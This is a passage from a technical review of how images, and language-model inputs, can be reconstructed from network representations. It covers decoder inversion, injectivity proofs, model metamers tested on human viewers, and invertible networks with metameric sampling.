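so the representation narrows down the set of images, and $p(x)$, what images are usually like, supplies everything else. The better the decoder's knowledge of $p(x)$, the more convincing the parts it makes up. Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning Source and Velocity*, say outright that detail which the features don't determine has to be generated.

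In *FeatInv*, Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) adapted a pretrained diffusion model, which turns noise into an image over many steps, to reconstruct photographs from ResNet-50's last 7-by-7 grid of activations. ResNet-50's top prediction was the same for the reconstruction and the original in 63% of 10,000 cases. As a baseline, they gave the unadapted model only the name of a class and its broader category, and ResNet-50 recognised the class in 68% of the pictures. Getting the class right is therefore no evidence that the decoder recovered anything beyond the class. For SwinV2, a newer vision transformer, the reconstructions did better than the pictures generated from names, at 81% against 72%.

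One way to separate what the representation supplies from what the decoder adds is to run the decoder repeatedly on the same representation with different random numbers. Whatever changes between outputs is something the representation doesn't fix, or at least something the decoder can't recover from it. Teterwak and colleagues found that pose, size and position changed, that mirror images appeared, and that the standard ResNet's reconstructions varied more than the adversarially trained one's. *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* (Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent, 2021) did the same with a diffusion decoder on ResNet-50's 2,048-number vector. Background details and the object's style varied freely when the network had learned from class labels, but less when it had learned without them. Both kinds of network preserved the background's colour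 palette, which fits Teterwak and colleagues' finding that the background survives in general but not in detail.

A feature that stays constant across reconstructions is weaker evidence about the representation than one that varies. Dosovitskiy and Brox point out that adding random numbers to their decoder would not produce varied outputs, because the training data contains only one image per representation and nothing in the objective encourages variety. A feature can also stay constant because it hardly varies in photographs. Teterwak and colleagues' decoder produced no upside-down pictures, but animals in ImageNet are nearly always upright, so the decoder could have learned to draw them that way without using the logits.

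Another check is to run the reconstruction through the original network and compare representations. Bordes and colleagues ranked the original image against 50,000 validation images by closeness to the reconstruction, and for a ResNet-50 trained without labels, the original's average rank was 1.00. Teterwak and colleagues' reconstructions did less well. The classifier assigned reconstructions of correctly classified photographs to the same class in 54% of cases for the adversarially trained ResNet and 49.3% for the standard one. Reconstructions that look good to people can evidently lose much of the information the classifier relied on.

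This check can catch decoder output that contradicts the representation, but not added details that the network doesn't respond to. In the worked example, an added sofa would pass because $R(x)$ doesn't depend on $x_2$. Mahendran and Vedaldi's barely recognisable images would also pass.

I think the most informative of the three checks is to use pictures unlike anything in the decoder's training data, since it can't fill in their details from what it learned in training. Teterwak and colleagues tested ImageNet-trained classifiers and decoders on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, and small photographs from another dataset. The reconstructions were substantially better from the adversarially trained ResNet than from the standard one. When they rotated photographs by 90 degrees, textures such as background brush were reconstructed fairly well, but animals were badly distorted. Some of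 the animal's shape in an ordinary reconstruction therefore probably depends on the animal being upright, though this test can't show whether the classifier or the decoder is responsible. Neukirch and colleagues tried artworks and found that the content was preserved better than the style. A failure on unfamiliar pictures is ambiguous, because a decoder may work poorly on representations unlike those it was trained on, as *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) notes.

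### Grids of features from newer networks

Recent reconstructions are much more accurate, partly because they start from far more numbers. ResNet-50's last grid has 100,352 numbers, and averaging over its cells reduces them to the 2,048 of $R(x)$. When Neukirch and colleagues trained their decoder on the averages, the share of reconstructions with the same predicted class fell from 63% to 22%. The average cell-by-cell cosine similarity to the original grid also fell, from a median of 0.40 to 0.09. The second comparison is a little unfair, since an average can't determine what was in each cell. Bordes and colleagues' success with averaged vectors also suggests that the decoder is partly responsible for the poor results.

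Newer vision transformers such as DINOv2 and DINOv3, both trained without labels, keep a vector for every patch. The base version of DINOv3 outputs 768 numbers for each patch of 16 by 16 pixels, the same as the number of colour values in the patch, so the network doesn't have to compress anything. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) reports that decoders trained on unmodified DINOv2 features reconstruct images as well as or better than the autoencoder built for the image generator Stable Diffusion. But *DINO-Tok* (2025) finds that the deep features lose texture, and adds features from a shallow layer to restore it. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) gets better reconstructions by combining the last several layers.

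*Super-Resolution in The Right Latent Space* (2026) measured pixel detail and class information at every layer of the large DINOv3 model. From the first layer to the last, reconstruction accuracy fell from 40.95 to 28.09 decibels, meaning the typical pixel error grew from about 0.9% to 3.9% of the brightness range. Meanwhile, a linear probe's accuracy at identifying the ImageNet class rose from 6.5% to 83.6%. The small decoders in this test were fitted to only a few images, so the trend is more trustworthy than the absolute values. Later layers can't add information about the input, so the rise in probe accuracy means that the class becomes easier to read out. The vectors in these layers still contain a great deal of pixel detail.

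Images can also be partly reconstructed from much smaller representations. *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details* reconstructs 256-by-256 images from DINOv2's four register tokens, which are extra vectors that don't correspond to any particular image patch.

The four vectors in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details* (2026) contain a total of 3,072 numbers, not many more than ResNet-50's 2,048. The paper's main examples are hand-picked.

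Perera and colleagues tested their reconstruction method on five networks, including DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, a model trained on images and text. They needed only pairs of images and feature grids, not the networks' weights. The method first predicts an average reconstruction and how uncertain each region is. It then turns a sample from that prediction into a picture using flow matching, which learns to move a random starting point step by step towards a realistic image. CLIP classified 79 to 81% of the reconstructions the same way as the originals.

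Perera and colleagues reconstructed images from the features of Swin, a vision transformer, and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. The reconstructions were about equally close to the originals in LPIPS (0.159 for Swin and 0.171 for ConvNeXt). Yet the cosine distance between the features of the reconstruction and the original was 0.591 for Swin and only 0.052 for ConvNeXt. Such distances aren't strictly comparable across networks, but the gap suggests that a reconstruction can look like the original even when its features differ greatly. When Perera and colleagues compressed ConvNeXt's features heavily, its classification accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points, while a separate model's score for segmenting objects in the reconstructions fell from 65.9% to 37.7%. Much of the recoverable detail evidently made little difference to the classifier's decisions.

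### Why matched pairs and good reconstructions can coexist

The worked example shows how decoders can recover so much from representations even though a photograph of a dog can have a car's representation. Given $R(x) = 1$, a decoder trained on natural photographs draws a dog. This is correct for the target photograph but wrong for the altered source, which has the same representation.

Teterwak and colleagues saw something similar when they slightly altered a photograph of a fire engine so that the standard ResNet misclassified it. The reconstruction from its logits changed colour and shape and no longer looked like a fire engine. Others had reconstructed images from an older type of image feature, and had also made unrelated images nearly indistinguishable in terms of that feature. Mahendran and Vedaldi had explained this in the same way: the matches required structured noise that is very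 unlikely in natural images. Recovery can therefore work well among photographs even though the distance claim fails for arbitrary images.

### Invertible without being organised by meaning

Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, added random noise to a network's features before trying to recover the image from them. In the lower layers of VGG19, an older convolutional classifier, they recovered the picture almost exactly even when the noisy features had a correlation of only 0.3 with the originals. Lower and middle layers of DINOv2 and lower layers of CLIP behaved similarly. They also recovered nearly all the words from lower layers of the language models BERT and OPT-350m, but GPT-2 did worse. They attribute these results to redundancy, since these layers have many more numbers than they need to identify an input, so errors in some of them hardly matter. Vectors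 that are far apart can therefore yield the same picture. But the noisy vectors may not be the representation of any image, so this isn't evidence that two similar photographs have representations that are far apart.

For language models there is even a proof that the input is recoverable in principle. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that, with probability one, different prompts give different vectors at the last position of a standard transformer. A function with this property is called injective. For two prompts $s$ and $s'$ and weights $\theta$, the proof considers

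$$h(\theta) = \|r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\|_2^2,$$

where $r$ is the last-position vector, and runs as follows:

1. Every component of the model is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so $h$ is too.
2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume.
3. Some hand-chosen weights separate the two prompts, so $h$ is not zero everywhere. Randomly drawn weights therefore have probability zero of making the prompts collide.
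4. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the same holds for all pairs at once.
5. Gradient descent almost surely doesn't move the weights into the exceptional set, so the property survives training.

Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in about 5 billion comparisons between prompts. They also recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, without errors, from GPT-2 Small's vectors by trying candidate tokens one position at a time. The method needs the vectors at every position, and they leave efficient recovery from only the last vector to future work.

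The theorem assumes exact real numbers. von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, found no collisions at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but a few at 4 bits. Some collisions must exist even at 32-bit precision, because Llama-3.1-8B's last vector has 4,096 numbers, or 131,072 bits, while distinguishing all possible 8,000-token prompts takes about 136,000 bits. Nikolaou and colleagues leave vision transformers as an open problem. ResNet-50 falls outside the proof because it sets negative activations to zero, which is not a real-analytic operation.

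The result concerns internal vectors, so identical answers to different prompts don't contradict it. A blog post with the same title, *Language models are injective and hence invertible*, describes thousands of people posting screenshots of ChatGPT to try to refute it. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds a distinction that parallels the one for images. Language models are invertible if only real token sequences count as inputs, but an arbitrary input constructed to reproduce a model's output need not resemble the original at all.

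Injectivity also holds for a randomly initialised model that has learned nothing about language, so it can't be evidence that distances follow meaning. It requires only that different inputs get different vectors, however those vectors are arranged. For example, the raw pixels of a photograph allow perfect reconstruction, yet by pixel distance a striped pattern is closer to plain grey than to the same stripes moved sideways. Injectivity also doesn't show which information a model uses. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026), a follow-up to the proof, treats the relation between the recoverable signal and the directions that matter for prediction as a separate, open question.

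## Showing people the images a network treats as equal

Most reconstruction methods bias their results towards natural-looking images, but Feather and colleagues left out this bias. They started from random noise, searched for an image that gave a network nearly the same activations as a photograph, and asked people what the image showed. If a network discards only what people ignore when they recognise an object, people should be able to name the object in the new image.

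Feather and colleagues call such an image a model metamer. The term comes from research on colour vision, where two lights are metamers if they look identical despite containing different wavelengths. A model metamer differs physically from a photograph but produces nearly the same activations at one chosen layer of a network.

### How to make a metamer

The search reduces the same normalised distance as the search for matched pairs, computed over all activations at the chosen layer. Every colour value starts near mid-grey with a little random variation, so the initial image doesn't favour any kind of object. Gradient descent then runs for 24,000 steps, with a maximum step length that halves every 3,000 steps.

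Many layers set negative values to zero. The gradient there is also zero, so it provides no information about how to activate an inactive unit. Feather and colleagues avoided this problem by treating the gradient of that operation as 1 everywhere at the matched layer, while computing the activations as usual.

The search never matches the activations exactly, so they kept a metamer only if it passed two checks:

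1. The match had to be better than chance. They compared the activations of a million random pairs of natural training examples, using two kinds of correlation and a signal-to-noise ratio. The metamer's match to its photograph had to fall outside the range of these random pairs on all three measures.
2. The network had to give the metamer and the photograph the same class. For networks without a classifier, they trained a linear one for this purpose.

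The second check turned out to be nearly redundant, because very few images passed the first and failed it.

### Why people name the image instead of comparing it

Colour researchers test whether people can tell two lights apart. That test would be too strict for an object classifier. A person can tell two pictures of a dog apart by the colour of the sofa, but a network that only has to name the animal can reasonably discard the sofa. Feather and colleagues therefore tested whether people put the metamer in the same category as the photograph. A metamer that people can't name would also fail the stricter test, because they could easily tell it from the photograph.

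Passing the test proves little, because a network that copied its input would pass perfectly. The only image it would match to a photograph is the photograph itself. Early layers pass for roughly this reason, as their metamers closely resemble the original pictures. Failure is more informative, because it means that the layer's activations don't determine something people need to recognise the object.

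Feather and colleagues used 400 ImageNet photographs, 25 from each of 16 everyday categories such as bear, chair and truck. Each participant saw only one version of each photograph, either the original or a metamer from one layer of one network. The image appeared for 300 milliseconds, followed by a patch of noise for another 300, and the participant then clicked one of 16 icons. Participants who guessed would be right 6.25% of the time. In a laboratory pilot with other photographs, people named 88.8% of the unaltered photographs correctly, and the online participants did at least as well.

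### What people saw

Two experiments, with 22 and 21 participants, covered ten vision networks, five trained only on ImageNet and five trained on larger datasets. For all ten, people recognised fewer of the metamers from later layers, and their accuracy was near chance at the latest layers. The networks classified their own metamers about as accurately as the original photographs.

Many of the late-layer metamers looked like static. Participants' answers at late layers had no reliable pattern, whereas a faint trace of the object might have led people to make consistent mistakes, such as choosing "cat" for dogs.

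An earlier paper, *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (2019), introduced the method and found the same decline for images and speech. In the published reviews (NeurIPS, 2019), one reviewer pointed out that some activations had a correlation of only 0.9 with the original's and that matching seemed harder in deeper layers, so imperfect matches might explain part of the effect. The later study largely answers this concern, because its correlations were generally close to 1 and the remaining variation in match quality didn't predict which metamers people could recognise.

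In the matched pairs on ResNet-50, the altered picture looked like a dog because the search had started from a dog. The search for a metamer starts from an image with nothing recognisable in it, so any bear in the final image has to come from matching the network's response to the bear photograph. At late layers of ordinary networks, that match can be close even when people can't see a bear in the image.

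### Speech, unlabelled images and graphs

Feather and colleagues also tested two speech networks. These first convert a recording into a cochleagram, which is modelled on the inner ear and shows how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. Participants heard a two-second clip and typed the word in the middle, choosing from 793 words. Their accuracy again fell sharply for metamers made from late layers, which sounded like noise.

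Learning from class labels isn't the cause either. Feather and colleagues tested four self-supervised networks, which learn without labels by giving similar representations to different crops or other variants of the same photograph. Some had more recognisable metamers at intermediate layers than networks of the same design trained with labels, but recognition still approached chance at the end of the network. This is a little surprising, because the training encourages invariance to changes that mostly don't affect what people see, but the networks evidently acquire other invariances too.

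Networks depend more on texture than people do, but this does not fully explain why people struggle to recognise the networks' metamers either. Training on stylised images, whose textures no longer indicate the class, makes a network rely more on shape, yet it made no detectable difference to how recognisable the metamers of ResNet-50 and AlexNet were.

*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to networks that classify linked items, such as papers that cite one another. These networks combine each item's features with those of the items it is linked to. Xu and colleagues kept the links fixed and searched for different features that gave nearly the same activations at the first layer. For a standard graph network on Cora, a dataset of scientific papers, the new features had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to the originals,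 yet 96.4% of the papers kept their predicted label. In deeper networks, features found by matching activations at later layers were even less consistent with the originals.

People can't recognise a paper from such a list the way they can recognise a bear in an image, so Xu and colleagues had to use numerical similarity instead of human judgement. Their results show that strong invariance also occurs outside vision and hearing, but are weaker evidence that the lost information matters to people.

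### What makes metamers easier to recognise

Adversarial training made metamers substantially more recognisable. Feather and colleagues tested five adversarially trained vision networks, based on ResNet-50 and AlexNet, and all of them had more recognisable metamers than the standard versions. Training with random changes of the same size didn't have this benefit, so the changes have to be ones that would mislead the network.

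Despite the improvement, people still recognised late-layer metamers less often than photographs for every network. The 16-way task also makes metamers seem more recognisable than they are, because people can pick the right icon from a short list even when an image is badly distorted.

Adversarial training helped the speech networks more when it altered the cochleagram than when it altered the sound wave, and this held for both network designs. Altering the sound wave helped in four of five cases.

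It isn't obvious why adversarial training should help with this problem, because the training targets excessive sensitivity, while metamers reveal excessive invariance. In the earlier worked example, removing the network's response to the faint pattern fixed the excessive sensitivity and part of the excessive invariance. Something similar may happen in real networks, but Feather told MIT News that "we don't really know why it has that effect".

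If robustness itself made metamers recognisable, the most robust networks should have the most recognisable ones. Across 26 vision networks, robustness and recognisability had a correlation of 0.73, but this mostly reflected the gap between adversarially trained networks and the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant (p = 0.099). This is only weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because a moderate correlation could easily go undetected with 25 networks.

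A comparison of two modified versions of AlexNet is more convincing. LowpassAlexNet smooths grids of activations before shrinking them. This largely prevents aliasing, in which keeping only some of the values can turn a fine pattern into a false coarse one, just as a striped shirt can shimmer on television. VOneAlexNet starts with fixed filters modelled on the first visual area of the brain and adds noise to their responses during training.

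Both networks were more robust to adversarial examples than the standard AlexNet, and they were about equally robust to these examples and to Sabour and colleagues' matching attack. Yet LowpassAlexNet's metamers were much easier to recognise, so a network's result on the matched-pair test doesn't determine its result on the metamer test. Reducing aliasing made metamers easier to recognise mainly at intermediate layers, with little improvement at the final layers.

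Changing the search can also make the images more recognisable without changing the network. Feather and colleagues added the smoothness and colour-range penalties of Mahendran and Vedaldi to the search on a standard AlexNet. People recognised more of the resulting images, but fewer than for the adversarially trained network. The penalties also tended to worsen the activation matches. With the strongest smoothness penalty, only 2 of 400 metamers passed the checks at the first layer tested.

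Other common measures of network quality were poor predictors of metamer recognition. Robustness to unusual pictures, such as line drawings and silhouettes, had a slightly negative, non-significant correlation with metamer recognition (about -0.17). The five ImageNet networks in the first experiment included the first, second and fourth best on a benchmark for predicting neural activity in the visual cortex, and their late-layer metamers were just as unrecognisable. A network can therefore predict brain responses to ordinary pictures well and still treat an unrecognisable image as equivalent to a picture of a familiar object.

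### Invariances peculiar to one network

People might fail to recognise a metamer for either of two reasons. Networks might all respond to some pattern that people can't see, perhaps because it predicts the class in photographs. Or each network might have accidental invariances of its own. To find out which, Feather and colleagues tested each network's metamers on the other networks.

The other networks generally couldn't recognise late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet-50 either, but they did better with those from adversarially trained networks. Across 219 combinations of vision network and layer, the average accuracy of other networks on a set of metamers strongly predicted people's accuracy, as it did across 144 combinations for speech. Part of this correlation must come from depth, since almost any network or person can recognise an early-layer metamer that looks like the original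 photograph. But the correlation also fits the differences between types of network at the same depth.

The worked example makes the inference clearer. The first network computes $R(x) = x_1 + 20\,x_3$, where $x_1$ is a visible dog and $x_3$ a faint pattern. Suppose a second network responds to the pattern in the opposite way:

$$R'(x) = x_1 - 20\,x_3$$

Both networks output 1 for an ordinary picture of a dog. As before, adding about 0.05 of the faint pattern to an empty picture is enough to match the first network's output. The second network outputs about -1 for the resulting metamer, so it doesn't recognise the dog, and neither would a person. If the second network had responded to the pattern as the first did, it would have recognised the metamer when people couldn't. Feather and colleagues found little sign that standard vision networks recognise each other's metamers when people can't.

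They conclude that the networks have invariances that the task does not require, and that many of these are specific to one network. The matched pairs on CaffeNet fit this conclusion, since they were also specific to one network. Adversarial training probably removes some of these network-specific invariances, because other networks recognise more of the metamers after it. If it only replaced them with different network-specific invariances, other networks would still fail to recognise the metamers.

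A NeurIPS reviewer of the 2019 paper suggested that metamers made for one person's brain might be unrecognisable to everyone else, in which case private invariances would be a normal feature of any recognition system. Feather and colleagues reply that changes to training and architecture reduce these invariances, so they aren't inevitable. That doesn't show that people lack them, and nobody can currently run the search on a human brain to check. Either way, a network that treats static as a bear fails to record what a person would say the image shows, which is the question here.

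### Matching several networks at once

If private invariances are the problem, an image that matches several networks at once should be easier to recognise. This is what happens in the example. Matching both networks to the picture of a dog requires

$$x_1 + 20\,x_3 = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad x_1 - 20\,x_3 = 1,$$

and the only solution is $x_1 = 1$ and $x_3 = 0$. The dog has to appear. The sofa doesn't, because neither network responds to it.

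Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, generated images to match sets of three or four ImageNet classifiers. Their program adjusted each image for ten steps to match one network, then ten to match the next, and so on in rotation. They tested layers at about 20%, 50% and 80% of each network's depth and measured how often roughly 25 other networks recognised the images. For the late layers, the average accuracy was 41.9%, although it varied a lot between the recognising networks. In most earlier experiments it had been below 20%.

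The results depended heavily on the type of network. Late-layer metamers stayed recognisable for sets of convolutional networks, whether standard or adversarially trained. Those for standard vision transformers were neither natural-looking nor recognisable, while those for adversarially trained transformers looked natural, but other networks still recognised them poorly. Cancelling out the idiosyncrasies of individual networks should have helped the transformers too, so perhaps transformers share some invariances that other networks lack, or perhaps the search works less well on them.

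This is decent support for the idea of private invariances, but it has gaps. A layer at 80% of the depth isn't the penultimate layer, where people had the most trouble. Lukas and colleagues also changed other parts of the search, so matching several networks may not explain the whole improvement. Finally, the images were recognised only by networks, which are a good substitute for people on the metamers of single networks, but nobody has checked whether this holds for images made using several networks.

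A more detailed study, *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models* (Ono, Yamashita and colleagues, 2026), suggests that "private" is too simple a description. The researchers used the activations of 80 pretrained image classifiers from 15 families, such as ResNet, VGG and ViT, to predict brain scans of eight people looking at photographs. They fitted a separate model for each combination of classifier, person and brain area, 1,280 in total. The two areas were V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and hV4, a middle one.

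For each target photograph, Ono and colleagues searched for a single image that preserved the brain responses predicted by every model in a family. They made 9,000 images and tested whether each also preserved the predictions of the other families. An error of 0 means the predicted responses are identical, and an error of 1 is the average squared difference between the predicted responses to two unrelated photographs. The average error was 0.087 for the family used to make the image and 0.413 for other families.

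The error is lower within a family largely because the search had matched those same models. The error between families, 0.413, is more interesting. It is well above 0, so the families have different invariances even after Ono and colleagues fitted them to the same brain data. But it is also well below 1, so much of what one family's images preserve carries over to the others.

The differences between families were also consistent. When Ono and colleagues split the target photographs into halves, the pattern of which families' images preserved which other families' responses was almost the same in both (reliability 0.977). In one representative case, VGG's images preserved other families' responses relatively well, but the other families' images preserved VGG's less well. MobileNet, a family of small networks, showed the reverse pattern. One possible explanation is that VGG is invariant to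 fewer changes in an image, so an image that matches VGG's responses also preserves most of what the other families respond to. Ono and colleagues caution that unequal family sizes and differences in how well the search works could also contribute.

This study provides little direct evidence about objects, because V1 and hV4 are early and middle visual areas, the models predict brain responses instead of classes, and no human viewers took part. It is mainly relevant to the argument about invariances, which seem to be partly shared and partly specific to a family.

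### Does starting from noise make the test unfair?

People won't encounter these metamers outside a laboratory. They look like static, and training doesn't specify how a network should respond to most kinds of static. Feather and colleagues accept that it is unsurprising for systems that match on natural images to differ on other images, because many different functions fit the same training photographs.

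Starting from noise can't be the whole explanation for the failures. The same procedure gives recognisable images at the early layers of standard networks, and adversarial training makes the late-layer images more recognisable. Nanda and colleagues also found that the choice of starting image made no significant difference to their measurements. Their crowd workers rarely matched the standard ResNet-50's images to the target photograph, but matched those from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 99.5% of the time. In a harder version with three similar photographs to choose from, they matched 97% of the adversarially trained network's images correctly. These scores are probably so much higher than Feather and colleagues' because choosing between a few visible options is easier than naming an object from scratch.

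Starting from noise limits what we can learn from metamers. Like the matched pairs, they don't show whether distances follow content among ordinary photographs. They also don't show what fraction of a photograph's pre-image is unrecognisable, because gradient descent doesn't sample that set evenly. Ono and colleagues say it remains untested whether their findings would hold for more natural-looking metamers.

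But setting metamers aside for this reason weakens the claim, just as it did for the matched pairs. We can infer from the representation that a bear is present only if we already know that the input was an ordinary photograph.

### Starting from a photograph and asking people

A newer method uses no noise and explores which images people can't tell apart. In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) started with a real photograph, changed it in a direction taken from an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and used people's answers to decide how large the next change should be. To find the directions, they measured which of the network's features tended to be active together across 1,000 photographs and extracted three main components at the first layer, an intermediate layer and the penultimate layer.

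Eight people took part. In each trial, a participant saw the original and the altered picture in random order, then saw one of them again and said which of the two it was. Two correct answers in a row made the next change smaller, and a mistake made it larger. The procedure settles at the size of change that people detect about 71% of the time.

People noticed changes along the first layer's directions only when the changes were larger than those they noticed along the later layers' directions, according to several measures of image difference, including pixel contrast and LPIPS. Kamao and colleagues conclude that the network's early features match human vision less well than its later ones.

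This seems to contradict the metamer results, where early layers do best and late layers worst. But the experiments measure different things. Kamao and colleagues change the network's features and see whether people notice, whereas Feather and colleagues hold the activations fixed and see whether people still recognise the object. A network can do well on the first test and badly on the second. Suppose that

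$$R(x) = x_1 + x_2,$$

where $x_1$ is a visible dog and $x_2$ a visible sofa. Changing $R$ always requires changing something that people can see, so the network would do well on Kamao and colleagues' test. Yet a picture of only a sofa has exactly the same representation as a picture of only a dog.

The placement of the pictures may also have affected the comparison. They appeared 4 to 12 degrees from where participants were looking, where people see fine detail poorly, so changes to early features could have been harder to notice. Adversarial training also discourages a network from responding to invisible changes, so the later layers of a standard ResNet-50 might not do nearly as well.

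## Invertible networks that show what a classifier ignores

The matched pairs and metamers so far came from a search, which gives only approximate matches and proves little when it fails. Jacobsen and colleagues avoided both problems by training a classifier that can run backwards exactly. It can take a full set of class scores, together with the numbers it doesn't use for its decision, and compute the one image that produces them.

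### Running a network backwards

Nobody can run ResNet-50 backwards exactly, because it sets negative activations to zero and averages over positions, and both steps discard information. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built a similar network from reversible blocks. In its simplest form, a block splits its input into halves $a$ and $b$ and computes

$$a' = b, \qquad b' = a + f(b),$$

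where $f$ is a short stack of ordinary convolutional layers. To undo the block, compute

$$b = a', \qquad a = b' - f(a').$$

The function $f$ can discard information, because the block also passes on an intact copy of $b$. For example, let $f(b) = b^2$, $a = 3$ and $b = 2$. The output is $(2, 7)$, and running the block backwards gives $b = 2$ and $a = 7 - 4 = 3$. The copy preserves the sign of $b$, which squaring loses. ResNet-50 shrinks its grid by dropping values, whereas i-RevNet does so by moving neighbouring values into the same cell.

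A version of i-RevNet with 181 million weights chose the wrong class for 24.7% of ImageNet images (its top-1 error), the same as ResNet-50. A version with 29 million weights, close to ResNet-50's 26 million, had an error of 26.7%. So a classifier doesn't need to discard information in its earlier layers to do well.

i-RevNet is invertible only up to its final averaging step and linear classifier. Jacobsen and colleagues removed both in their fully invertible RevNet, a hybrid of i-RevNet and the invertible image generator Glow. The network outputs as many numbers as it receives. On ImageNet, 1,000 of them serve directly as the logits, $z_s$, and the rest, $z_n$, do not affect the decision. For an image of 150,528 colour values, that leaves 149,528 unused variables. The simpler ending raised the top-1 error to 29.5%.

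### Metameric sampling

To find out what the logits leave open, Jacobsen and colleagues combine the logits of one image with the unused variables of another. With a dog and a car, for example, the procedure is:

1. Run the dog photograph through the network and keep its logits, $z_s^{\text{dog}}$.
2. Run the car photograph through the network and keep its unused variables, $z_n^{\text{car}}$.
3. Join the two lists and run the network backwards:

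$$x^* = F^{-1}\big(z_s^{\text{dog}},\; z_n^{\text{car}}\big)$$

They call this metameric sampling. Running $x^*$ forwards again gives the dog's scores, apart from rounding error, but $x^*$ looks like the car. The scores therefore don't determine what kind of object the image shows. If they did, $x^*$ would show a dog, perhaps with the background or lighting of the car photograph.

The earlier worked example shows how this can happen. There, $x_1$ is a visible dog, $x_2$ a sofa and $x_3$ a faint pattern. Let the network compute

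$$z_s = x_1 + 20\,x_3, \qquad z_n = (x_1, x_2).$$

This is invertible, since $x_3 = (z_s - x_1)/20$. A picture of a dog on a sofa, $(1, 1, 0)$, has the score $z_s = 1$, and an empty picture has the unused variables $z_n = (0, 0)$. Running the network backwards from this score and these unused variables gives $(0, 0, 0.05)$, an empty picture with a faint pattern. Gradient descent found almost the same image, but this method needs no search. The network also encodes the visible dog in $z_n$, which has no effect on the decision.

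### Levels of equality

Write $F_i(x)$ for the activations at layer $i$, $F(x)$ for the logits and $D(x)$ for the predicted class. The three corresponding pre-images of an image $x$ lie inside one another:

$$\{x' : F_i(x') = F_i(x)\} \;\subseteq\; \{x' : F(x') = F(x)\} \;\subseteq\; \{x' : D(x') = D(x)\}$$

This is the earlier rule about equality at successive layers, extended to the predicted class.

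Jacobsen and colleagues define an invariance-based adversarial example as an image $x'$ that lies in one of these pre-images of $x$ but has a different label according to a person, $o$:

$$G(x') = G(x), \qquad o(x') \neq o(x),$$

where $G$ is $F_i$, $F$ or $D$. At the level of the decision this is easy to satisfy. If a network calls a photograph of a wolf a dog, the wolf is an invariance-based adversarial example for every dog that the network classifies correctly. Equal logits are a much stronger condition, because the network then also assigns the same probability to each of the other 999 classes.

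The definition sets no limit on the size of the change, which can be as small as an extra stroke on a handwritten digit. The definition also depends on the reference image, so $x^*$ is an ordinary adversarial example when we compare it with the car instead of the dog. *Adversarial Attack Type I* (2018) uses another name for much the same failure, in which a large change to the input leaves the classification the same.

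### Spheres, digits and photographs

In the simplest test, which uses no images, the network must decide whether a point in 100 dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 1 or a sphere of radius 10 with the same centre. The point's distance from the centre is enough to decide. The invertible network of Jacobsen and colleagues reached essentially 100% accuracy. Yet in the plane through a data point and one of its metamers, they could move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's prediction. A separate classifier trained on $z_n$ did not make this error in that plane, so $z_n$ contained information about the radius that the network's decision ignored.

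A network can be highly accurate on such a task without learning the right rule. The task comes from *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), which used spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. One of its networks rotates the input and then computes a weighted sum of the squared coordinates. After this network was trained on a million points, 325 of its 500 weights lay outside the range that a perfect classifier needs, but it made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere. For a random point, the errors from weights that are too large nearly cancel the errors from weights that are too small.

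*Adversarial Attack Type I* gives a version in which the blind spot is easy to calculate. The points lie in 100 dimensions, on an inner sphere of radius 0.8 or an outer one of radius 1. The network has only 90 hidden units, so it ignores at least 10 directions. Adding $1^2 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$ to an inner point's squared length along those directions moves it to the outer sphere without changing the output. Random points have only about a tenth of their squared length there, so ignoring these directions hardly affects accuracy. This network has a blind spot because its hidden layer is narrower than its input. An invertible network has no such bottleneck before the output, and it has a blind spot only when the decision uses $z_s$ alone.

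Metameric sampling gave the same result on ImageNet and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The picture that supplied the unused variables determined what the resulting image looked like, and Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that almost any content can be combined with any set of logits. Their evidence is example images rather than an experiment with viewers, but the effect is easy to see in them.

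Invertible networks are an unusual design, but a gradient-based matching attack on the logits of an ordinary ResNet-152 also produced altered photographs that kept their original appearance. Invertibility is therefore unlikely to cause the problem, although the attack matched the logits only approximately.

### How exact is exact?

A network that is invertible in theory can still fail to invert on a computer. In *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020) compared blocks that only add, like those above, with blocks that also multiply. Multiplying repeatedly by small numbers can shrink a value until rounding destroys it, and running the network backwards then magnifies the rounding error. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a classifier with multiplying blocks had 89.07% accuracy but an infinite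 reconstruction error. The version with adding blocks had 89.73% accuracy and remained invertible.

Inversion is less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 could reconstruct CIFAR-10 images, but on three other collections of natural images it gave infinite errors for 25 to 39% of the pictures. Metameric sampling also takes the network outside its training data, because no photograph produced the combination of $z_s$ and $z_n$. The result is easy to check by running the new image forwards through the network and comparing the scores.

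### Why ordinary training permits this

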